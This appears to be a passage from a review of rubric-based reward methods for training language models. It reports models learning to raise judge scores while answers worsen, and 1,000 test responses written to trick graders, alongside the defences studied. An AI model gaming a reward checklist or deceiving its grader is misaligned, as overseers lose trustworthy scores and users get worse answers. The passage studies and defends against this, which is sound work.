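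Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the same model without the checklist. This gap narrows as the model absorbs the checklist. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' score peaked.

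Other remedies change the checklist or the reward. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the checklist varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the content of the criteria but puts them into two to five groups. A group earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. On the lease question, an answer that gives the correct accrual of $4,875 but the wrong expense would earn 3 points out of 10 under a weighted sum. If the two criteria were in the same group, the answer would earn nothing for the accrual. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

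With this method, the consensus score after training was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the score on the individual criteria was also higher, at 35.0. The consensus score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria word for word, with no failure clauses, recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall score worked better than a weighted sum.

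Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduced the judge's role in training a model to answer questions about images. They used checklists written by other models. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model has no access to the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. A judge handles the remaining criteria.

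To test the design, the researchers wrote 1,000 faulty responses, including some that never gave a final answer and some meant to trick the grader. The last two columns show how often the grader gave these responses credit.

| Grading method | Accuracy on normal responses | Credited with no final answer | Credited when designed to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
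| Without the program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With the image and correct values visible to the grader | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

The three versions are almost equally accurate on normal responses, so an ordinary fidelity test would not have distinguished them. They differ only on the kind of answer a model might discover during training. After training on three different sets of questions, the model averaged 77.7% to 78.2% over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% when the reward depended only on the final answer.

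Yu and colleagues also set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. Like grouping, this stops a model from making up for a serious omission with easy points, but it makes the choice of essential criteria much more important. In the sodium bicarbonate checklist, a dose of about 150 mEq was essential. An answer with another safe dose would lose some of its points under a weighted sum but all of them under this rule, and the model would learn that only one dose is acceptable.
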